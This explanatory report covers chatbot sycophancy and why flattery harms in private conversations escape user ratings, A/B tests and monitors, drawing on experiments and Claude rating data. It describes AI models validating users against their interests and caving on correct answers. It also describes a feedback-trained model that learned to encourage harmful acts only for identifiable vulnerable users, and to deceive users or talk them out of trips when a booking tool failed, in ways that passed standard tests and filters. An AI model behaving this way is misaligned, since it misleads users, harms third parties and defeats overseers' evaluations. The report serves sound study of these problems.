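# Why flattery harms in private chatbot conversations escape user feedback and monitoring

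## What flattery harms are and who could notice them

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. A language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text to predict how writing continues, then trains it further to give answers that people find useful. Flattery harm is damage to the user, or to someone the user deals with, that results from a chatbot's unwarranted validation.

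The definition needs the word "unwarranted" because plenty of agreement is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only what they call inappropriate agreement, which is validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, Mediasat reported in *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), after a press briefing by its developer, OpenAI, on 2 December 2026. That is more than double the 500 million OpenAI gave in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement on an overly flattering update that it withdrew in April 2025. Google's Gemini app and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, according to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* by the Polish news channel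 TVN24, though monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable.

Only part of this use is personal. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was twice that, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Seeking advice seems to be more common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. The gap may be due to wording, since a person can ask what to text back to a boyfriend without thinking of it as emotional support. These figures count people who could receive unwarranted validation, but don't measure how many it has hurt.

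### False facts and flattered people

Early research on sycophancy dealt mostly with questions that have a right answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the word for cases where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways, and tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one example, the assistant correctly names China as the country that produced the most rice in 2020, the user replies that this doesn't sound right, and the assistant apologises and switches to India. When challenged this way, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong guess from the user, even one hedged with "I'm really not sure", lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked.

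These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method matters more here. In each test, the researchers knew the correct answer beforehand, so a program could count how often the assistant abandoned it.

Social sycophancy can't be checked against a correct answer in this way. Cheng and colleagues define it as affirming the users themselves, meaning their actions, perspectives and self-image. A chatbot can do this even when it contradicts what the user has said. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it disagrees with her statement but still flatters her.

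*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, explains the behaviour through the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the positive self-image that a person tries to keep up in company. A chatbot can protect a user's face by praising or excusing them. It can also do so in ways that are harder to spot, by hedging or by accepting the user's description of events and answering only the question asked. In one example, from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, the user had found no bins in a park and had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, commended the user's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. A human reader pointed out that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

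Researchers have no correct answers to check flattery against, so they compare models' responses with human judgements. Cheng and colleagues found that models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their answers to requests for advice, against 60% for people answering the same requests. In the 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, 11 models still affirmed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases. The community's verdicts were opinions based on one side of each quarrel, but a model that departs from them half the time, always in the asker's favour, is not exercising independent judgement.

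*FIGS* (2026), a paper on sycophancy in longer conversations, argues that ELEPHANT, the Cheng group's scoring method, counts warmth towards sycophancy. To test this, the paper used deliberately cold replies. These passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the paper's own check for calibrated validation, which is roughly whether a reply acknowledges the user as much as the situation warrants. A low ELEPHANT score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a good answer, and some of the gap between models and humans may be politeness.

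The moral test in ELEPHANT largely avoids that objection because it doesn't need a crowd to decide who was right. It presents the same conflict to the model from both sides, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model that backs whichever party is asking has contradicted itself. However, the test requires two conversations, and a person with a grievance has only one of them.

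### How chatbots learn from approval

Chatbots are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Sharma and colleagues outline. Crowd workers read two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which predicts which answer people would pick and gives each answer a score. The preference model then scores the chatbot's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can add other signals, such as verdicts from an AI judge or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which OpenAI says it has used.

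The score therefore predicts approval at the moment of reading. It does not reflect what the user did with the advice a week later unless someone finds a way to include that information.

Whether people's choices actually reward flattery is a separate matter, and the evidence has become more mixed. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

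P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on how the two answers compare on feature i, αᵢ is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of which answer people chose. But the effects were modest, with no single feature moving the probability by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

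Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worked at Meta, re-examined the question using three datasets of human preferences. For each, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate, and the researchers conclude that it is too broad to say that people like flattery and so teach models to flatter.

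One subset of their data weakens that reassurance. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, the dataset in which real users judge answers to their own requests, but slightly negative in Community Alignment. The researchers also note that a model can overgeneralize from good data. Even if most users in the data were right, training may still teach the model that agreement is rewarded.

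Flattery may also have sources other than human choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge, and inappropriate agreement ended up about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A chatbot may therefore flatter a user more when it has information about her.

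### A quarrel between sisters

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical example. A user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and it replies that she is right to cut contact. She thanks it and cuts contact. However, the sisters could have made up, and a sensible outsider who had heard both of them would have said so.

That last supposition appears nowhere in the conversation. If the sister had been violent or a thief, the user might have typed much the same account, and the chatbot's reply would have been sound advice. Whether the exchange was a flattery harm or a help depends on facts about both the user and the sister, who never took part in it.

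Faults in code, by contrast, are usually obvious and quick to appear. A user asks for a short program, runs it, and gets an error message within seconds. She is the one harmed, she is still in the conversation, and she knows exactly which answer caused the error. If she pastes the error into the chat or presses thumbs-down, the developer has a record of it. The developer could also find such errors without her by running similar programs itself, and could train on the results. There are exceptions, since a program can run without an error message and return a wrong number for years.

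In the quarrel example, the loss builds up over months of missed birthdays, and the sister bears half of it. The user may never regret the break, and if she does, she is likely to blame the quarrel itself before a chat she found comforting.

### Five possible observers

The user, the developer reading ratings, the people around the user, outside institutions, or automated monitoring could still detect that something went wrong.

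The user knows more about the quarrel than anyone else who might read the chat. But to judge the reply, she would need to know how her account reads to her sister, or what a frank friend would have told her, before she made up her mind. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in the preprint of their study that personal questions lack a ground truth, which makes social sycophancy hard for users and developers to assess in any one query. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better.

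The developer sees votes and usage figures. It may also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. The developer would learn of the harm this way only if a bad vote or a drop in use came after the consequences and could be traced to the conversation that caused them. In the example, it has a thank-you, possibly a thumbs-up, and a user with good reason to return.

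People around the user see what the user does but not the conversation. The sister notices that her calls go unanswered. A friend may notice that the user has become oddly certain about the decision. To link this to flattery, either would have to learn that a chatbot had a part in the decision and then read what it wrote, and they depend on the user for both.

Reporters, clinicians, courts and regulators can notice a harm only if someone comes forward, the conversation was recorded, and the damage is a kind their institution deals with. The press cases in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) involve delusions, abandoned psychiatric medication and a man's death. None of these institutions would take an interest in two sisters who no longer speak to each other. The brief also reports AI experts' warning that the April 2025 update was an obvious example of sycophancy and that more skilful forms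 will be harder to detect.

Automated monitoring is software that reads conversations in bulk, typically a classifier, which sorts each message, conversation or user into a category. Of the five, only automated monitoring could read the sister's case alongside millions of others without waiting for a complaint. It would need some sign in the text that the validation was unwarranted or that damage followed, and here the text is one person's account followed by her thanks. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built gives an idea of what such software can do. It labels the validity of each claim the user makes before it judges the reply, and it matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples. One of its seven labels is "unverifiable", for personal experience that outsiders cannot confirm, and much of what the user wrote about her sister would get that label. The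 human labellers also worked from text, so their agreement with the software cannot show that either judged the people involved correctly.

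## Why people harmed by validation approve of it

In the quarrel example, the user thanked the chatbot for advice that harmed her. Cheng and colleagues provide the fullest evidence that people usually react this way. They measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then ran experiments on how this affects people. Their October 2025 preprint had two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

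### How often chatbots take the user's side

The 11 models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models that anyone can download. The researchers gave them three sets of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a professional columnist or a Reddit user. The second was the 2,000 Reddit posts mentioned earlier. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

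For the advice requests and the harmful acts, GPT-4o labelled whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned. The researchers then calculated an action endorsement rate:

endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies)

On the advice requests, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The 48 appears to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its distance from the human rate. That would put the average model at about 87%. The distances range from 38 to 55 points, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, combines the advice requests with the Reddit posts, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

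On the Reddit posts, the models averaged 51%, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The human rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the verdict had gone against the writer. On the harmful acts, the models averaged 47%.

The rates for advice and for harmful acts exclude most of the models' replies. For the median model, only 885 replies to the advice requests and 1,432 replies to the harmful acts took an explicit stance. Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint that human annotators agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to distinguish endorsement from non-endorsement, but on 49% when they also had to recognise implicit endorsement and neutrality. The 87% is therefore a share of only the replies that took an explicit stance. When the researchers counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies to the advice requests, two of the smaller models endorsed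 users less often than people did.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran the ELEPHANT tests on a newer one, GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions. It validated the user in 78% of its answers and accepted the user's framing in 50%. When it was given the same conflict from each side, it cleared both parties of blame in 25% of 1,591 pairs.

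### What a single conversation did

Cheng and colleagues preregistered their experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Two experiments used written dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions about themselves and the adviser. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

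The live-chat experiment comes closer to private use. Its 800 participants each recalled a real conflict, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. In one published chat, the sycophantic version approves a participant's decision not to invite their sister.

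The table shows the difference, in scale points, between the sycophantic and critical conditions. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Dilemmas, tone varied (804 people) | Dilemmas, stated source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
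| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat raised people's conviction by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. The effects were larger in the dilemmas, at up to 62% and 28%. People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, which would explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for repair in the live chat, from −0.75 to −0.22, excludes zero but also includes quite small effects.

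Participants' messages to the other person followed the same pattern. After a critical reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

Neither tone nor source changed the effect on people's judgement. Participants who believed that an AI had written a reply trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it influenced them just as much. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that what matters is what the AI tells people about their actions (O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*). The effects also held after the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI, so they are not limited to a few gullible people.

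The design's one serious weakness is that the critical chatbot was instructed to disapprove, so each difference in the table combines the effects of approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

### Whether people can tell

The study provides only weak evidence that people cannot tell when an AI is being too agreeable. Stanford draws that conclusion in its summary because participants reported the sycophantic and critical AIs to be objective at the same rate. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote short reflections on the AI, which GPT-4o searched for remarks about fairness or objectivity. It found them in 7% of reflections on the sycophantic AI and 8% of those on the critical one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). More than nine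 in ten people in each group did not mention the subject, so their views on it are unknown. The researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory. It shows that some people will describe a one-sided adviser as fair, but not how many would fail to recognise one if asked.

The experiment that varied the stated source asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on conviction and willingness to repair among those who saw the adviser as more objective. But the researchers did not assign people to see it as objective, and the participants most persuaded by the reply may have rated the adviser as objective because it persuaded them.

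Chatbot flattery may be hard to recognise because it is rarely overt. According to Stanford University, the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional, but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

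Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, makes the narrower claim that users know models flatter them but don't know that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". This is an interpretation, since the questionnaire described in the preprint has no question about whether the conversation had changed the participant. Still, the researchers could see the change only by comparing hundreds of people who had talked to one version with hundreds who had talked to the other. A participant who rates herself 5 out of 7 for being in the right can't know that she would have answered 4 after a different chat.

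### Three weeks, and a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, partly filled both gaps, the short exposure and the missing neutral condition. Their longest study divided 1,364 US adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, into four groups for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with one version of GPT-4o, which was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the fourth group had none. To make the neutral version, the researchers used a second model call to strip validating language from each reply. They chose topics on which validation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

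Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those who used the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt better understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. They still preferred friends and family for personal advice, but by a smaller margin than users of the neutral chatbot did. The two groups' margins differed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

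Their satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people.

The same paper reports that most people chose a sycophantic AI over the alternatives, but in a separate experiment that lasted one sitting and did not use a census-matched sample. Its 500 participants had three turns with each of the three versions, without labels, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

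User approval may also stop rising as a chatbot becomes more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, participants rated the version told to put accuracy first below the unmodified model by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But the two versions told to be more sycophantic scored no better than the unmodified one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. If the result holds, a developer could make a chatbot considerably more sycophantic without seeing any change in its ratings.

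In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the more extreme of the two sycophantic versions ended up correct on 8.7% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model. The participants never saw those questions, so their ratings don't show that people knowingly prefer errors. A second study gave 198 people feedback on emails they had written and found no detectable difference in the quality of the finished emails.

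### How approval can survive the harm

People may approve of harmful validation because the conversation changes the standard by which they judge it. If a chatbot has persuaded a user that her sister treated her badly, she would find a reply that agrees perceptive and a question about her sister's side obtuse, and she would rate the agreeing reply highly because the chatbot had misled her.

This mechanism is an inference. Cheng and colleagues found that conviction and ratings of quality rose together, but did not test whether one caused the other. Someone who was already sure of herself would also rate agreement highly, without having changed her mind. Ibrahim and colleagues offer some evidence against the mechanism. They estimated how much of the sycophantic group's greater interest in AI advice could be explained by other things they measured. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of it,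 finding the conversations helpful for 48% and being in a good mood for 34%, with overlap between them, but greater certainty did not explain it. However, being certain of one's view is not quite the same as believing that one behaved well. None of these experiments tested the mechanism directly by having people rate the advice, hear the other party's account and then rate the advice again.

Timing may also explain the approval, since relief comes during the conversation and any harm comes later. The evidence for immediate relief is good. In a further experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot gave users more emotional support than a neutral one (0.54 standard deviations) and more of a sense of their own worth (0.73). Users did not rate it detectably higher for information or practical advice. The evidence for later harm is weaker. In the three-week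 study, participants continued to find the sycophantic chatbot helpful while reporting slightly less satisfaction with the people around them. Nobody followed participants for long enough to see whether those who lost a friend, for example, would then think worse of the advice.

Validation may also harm someone other than the user, such as her sister. The user has little reason to rate a reply lower because it harms her sister, and the sister can't rate it because she never sees the chat. This is also an inference, because the experiments collected ratings only from the person in the conversation. In the preprint's transcripts, the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one did so far more often.

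Finally, the user sees only one answer. *Science* and the preprint leave this untested, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines it with a mathematical argument and an experiment. Suppose a person holds a hypothesis h\*, and the chatbot supplies examples d that fit h\* instead of examples drawn from the world at large. A careful reasoner updates by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of any hypothesis h proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicts the example:

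p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

It is a standard result that, when the examples come from h\*, they favour h\* over any rival h on average:

E[log p(d | h\*) − log p(d | h)] ≥ 0

Her confidence in h\* therefore tends to grow whether or not h\* is true. Taking the examples for a fair sample is enough to cause this, even if she is neither vain nor careless.

In the experiment, people tried to discover a rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. The rule was that the numbers were even, but a person might guess that each number had to be two more than the last. A chatbot that answered with 8, 10, 12 would appear to confirm that guess, while 14, 2, 88 would disprove it. An ordinary chatbot's effect was indistinguishable from that of one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Among people who instead saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share with the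 ordinary chatbot.

Family quarrels are very different from numbers, but the same thing could happen with the user's account of her sister if the chatbot only develops her version. She may also stop looking for another version. In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had discussed their situation enough. They also expected to need more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations.

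Most people in the choice experiment picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying the other two, so a missing alternative can't be the whole explanation. But they were comparing styles of conversation and had not seen how things turned out for anyone who followed the advice.

### Short studies, stated intentions and deserved praise

The strongest reason to doubt how much harm validation does is a null result from Ibrahim and colleagues, who had 1,099 people discuss interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, and were no less willing to take that person's perspective. Three weeks of sycophancy also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from their critical chatbot, which made people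 doubt themselves. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, and a person can become surer of her own conduct without blaming anyone else more. An experiment by Rathje and colleagues, cited by Naveed and Fain, also found that sycophantic conversations made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain.

The experiments also rely heavily on what people say they would do. Participants reported their willingness to apologise and their intention to use a chatbot again, but they may not have done either in practice. Even the messages they wrote were part of a survey. Ibrahim and colleagues could observe whether participants dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. But participants earned a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence of whether unpaid users would leave a chatbot that challenged them.

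The three-week study was also short compared with the months a family rift takes to develop. Users might eventually tire of praise or learn to discount it. Their mood and certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly during the study, which fits that idea, but their sense that the chatbot understood them was still rising.

Another objection is that some of the validation was deserved. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, and the chatbot's instructions did not depend on who was right. Some participants must have received support they deserved, and others may have felt they should apologise for something that was not their fault. A lower average willingness to make amends is therefore harmful for some participants and healthy for others. The written dilemmas largely avoid this problem because a crowd had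 already judged the writer to be at fault, but they were not about the participants' own lives.

Some users notice the flattery on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects what people have written about ChatGPT's tendency to agree. Some concluded that its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. Others lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Several worried that constant validation lets people feel justified in cutting off relationships. But other users defended it as an accessible form of therapy, and according to one account, it improved a woman's mental health.

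Comments like these can't show how many users notice, because people who haven't noticed won't post about it. Reports of benefit deserve to be taken seriously, but someone harmed by validation might well write the same thing in the first few weeks.

Chatbots may be able to comfort users without siding with them. As O'Brien reports, Lee imagines an AI that validates how the user feels and also asks what the other person might be feeling. It is uncertain whether users would like it as much. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version to remain respectful, but participants still found it less respectful than the others. They could not determine whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

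## What ratings and A/B tests record, and what they miss

In the experiments described so far, researchers recruited people, gave them a chatbot and asked what they thought of it. Developers have a far larger record in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users choose to give. If users voted down the conversations that harmed them, developers could use these votes to find harm from flattery without running an experiment.

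### How users rate conversations that mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic, examined 563,612 interactions that users of the company's chatbot Claude had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of the votes, 79.8% were positive.

The researchers had a language model grade three kinds of risk in each interaction, from none to severe. Reality distortion potential means the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. Value judgment distortion potential means the user leaves moral verdicts to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is "toxic". Action distortion potential means the user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot, such as what to write to an ex.

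These categories are broader than flattery harm. But in a separate sample of Claude conversations, the most common form of reality distortion was sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what another person thinks or feels. A chatbot that assures a user that her sister has bad intentions would fit both descriptions.

For all three kinds of risk, interactions graded moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average interaction. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so subject matter alone doesn't explain it. Subject matter could have affected the votes because people who ask for code vote down when it fails, while people who ask about their love lives have no such test.

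They also looked for actualized distortion, where the transcript shows that the user adopted a false belief, or acted and regretted it. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average, but ratings were far below average where the transcript showed a distorted action or value judgment. The regretted actions typically involved sending a partner, a relative or an ex messages that the chatbot had drafted. Some users wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me".

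The low ratings for regretted actions partly reflect how the researchers identified those actions. They mostly identified them by the user's regret, and they graded only the turns leading up to the rated message, so these users had already expressed regret when they voted. The result therefore shows that people tend to give bad ratings when they realise they have been harmed and return to the conversation to say so. It can't show how people rate harmful actions that they don't regret or don't come back to report.

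False beliefs showed up in other ways. A user might write "you've opened my eyes", then end a relationship or confront a supposed conspirator. The researchers could therefore find people who had been misled without realising it. In the sample of ordinary conversations, most of these users expressed continued belief. A thumbs-up from such a user is sincere, and the developer can't tell it from a thumbs-up for good advice.

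The user who broke with her sister could end up in either group. She would probably give a thumbs-down if the chatbot wrote her farewell message and she came back in tears the same evening, but a thumbs-up is more likely if she remains convinced that her sister is impossible.

Sharma and colleagues note several limits. Each vote applied to a whole conversation, so users might have been rewarding something other than the distortion. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Users choose whether to vote, and may do so mainly after conversations that went very well or very badly. The grading model also made mistakes. These problems don't undermine the researchers' more cautious conclusion that if users noticed such risks and disliked them, the votes ought to show it.

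The monthly figures show how an approval rate can mislead on its own. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of positive votes rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, so a developer that tracked only approval would have seen almost steady improvement. Over the same period, the share of rated interactions with moderate or severe distortion potential also rose, though it stayed below 10%. Neither trend necessarily caused the other, since Claude became more capable and its users may have changed.

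### What a preference model rewards

Developers rarely train a chatbot on raw votes alone. They more often use a preference model, and Anthropic trains its own to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would also give high scores to the risky conversations that users rated highly.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a bad answer, such as a suspicion to confirm or a plea to be told what to do. A smaller model, instructed to validate users and give them orders, answered each one ten times. The researchers then kept the 360 conversations that most reliably produced "disempowering" answers, meaning those that support one of the three distortions.

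Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360, without the bad instructions. In a best-of-N test, the preference model scores N answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score, so a larger N selects more strongly for whatever the model scores highly. The share of disempowering answers among the winners barely changed as N grew. It would have risen if the preference model favoured such answers and fallen if it penalised them. For comparison, the researchers simulated one preference model that always chose a disempowering answer when it could and another that always avoided one.

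This result is better than expected from the thumbs data, since raw votes favoured the risky conversations and the preference model didn't. But it also means that this stage of training did little to remove such answers. Full reinforcement learning repeats the selection over thousands of steps, so a small bias could still have a larger effect there than in picking the best of 32. The grader was also noisy, and the researchers found answers that it had classified differently for no apparent reason.

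An answer can also be "disempowering" without being wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a parent has turned off the television and asks whether to give in to a toddler's tantrum. Both candidate answers recommend holding firm. The preference model scored the one that issued instructions at 1.246 and the one that added that the parent knew the child best at 0.559. Many parents would agree with that choice. In another example, which is closer to flattery harm, a user quarrelling with a roommate has drafted a text about late payments and begins to doubt whether to send it. An answer that called the message good and told the user to send it scored 1.026, while one that gave similar reasons but asked what the user was afraid of scored 0.626. These pairs were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

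### How a rare harm disappears in an average

Random assignment makes the two groups in an A/B test comparable, but a harm can still be too rare to show up in the results.

Suppose a developer collects a million votes on each of two versions of a chatbot. The new version harms the user in 0.076% of the rated conversations, and the old version in none. That figure is the share of ordinary Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential, and treating all of those as harmful is a simplification. Assume that 80% of votes are normally positive, which is close to the average in the Claude data but may not hold elsewhere. Assume also that harmed users vote as often as everyone else and that all their votes are negative.

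If p is the normal approval rate and h the share of harmful conversations, approval falls by

p × h = 0.80 × 0.00076 ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06 percentage points. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far the two groups' approval rates would typically drift apart by chance, is

√(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0006

which is also about 0.06 points. The harm is therefore about as large as the noise. Two identical versions would differ by at least this much in more than a quarter of such tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 6.8 million votes on each version.

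Even then, the developer would have to separate the harm from the update's other effects. If the same version also wrote better code and raised approval by half a point, the test would show a net gain of 0.44 points. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about chatbot training, asks in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* whether a flattering version of ChatGPT might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate (Lambert, 2025).

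Developers could reduce dilution by counting votes separately for conversations about relationships. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of these conversations. If all of those users were harmed and voted down, approval in this group would fall by 6.4 points, and ten thousand votes per version would be more than enough to detect the drop.

A rare harm can also be conspicuous in the votes if its victims know about it and are angry enough to vote more often than other users. If every harmed user voted and only one in a hundred others did, harmed users would cast about 7% of the votes, and overall approval would fall by more than five points.

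Both fixes depend on harmed users voting down. If 85% of them voted up instead, compared with 80% of other users, the new version's approval would rise by about 0.004 points, which is far too little to detect. Analyzing the relationship conversations separately would make the harmful version look better. Counting how often people return has the same weakness, since a user who has lost her sister may have more reason to talk to the chatbot.

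### What happens when developers train on votes

Votes can do more damage as a training signal than as a measurement, because training changes the chatbot in whatever way earns more of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation before any large developer had reported such a failure. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users and vote. After each round, they trained the chatbot on the conversations with the best and worst feedback.

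In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds, it began to encourage them. In a more realistic version, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves. It encouraged them but behaved properly with the other 98%, so an average over all users would have looked fine.

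Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change either. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the scores on those tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also tried using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking tool failed, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter. The filter was less likely to catch this new behavior.

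The users in Williams and colleagues' study were all simulated, and they rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had instructed them to. The study therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

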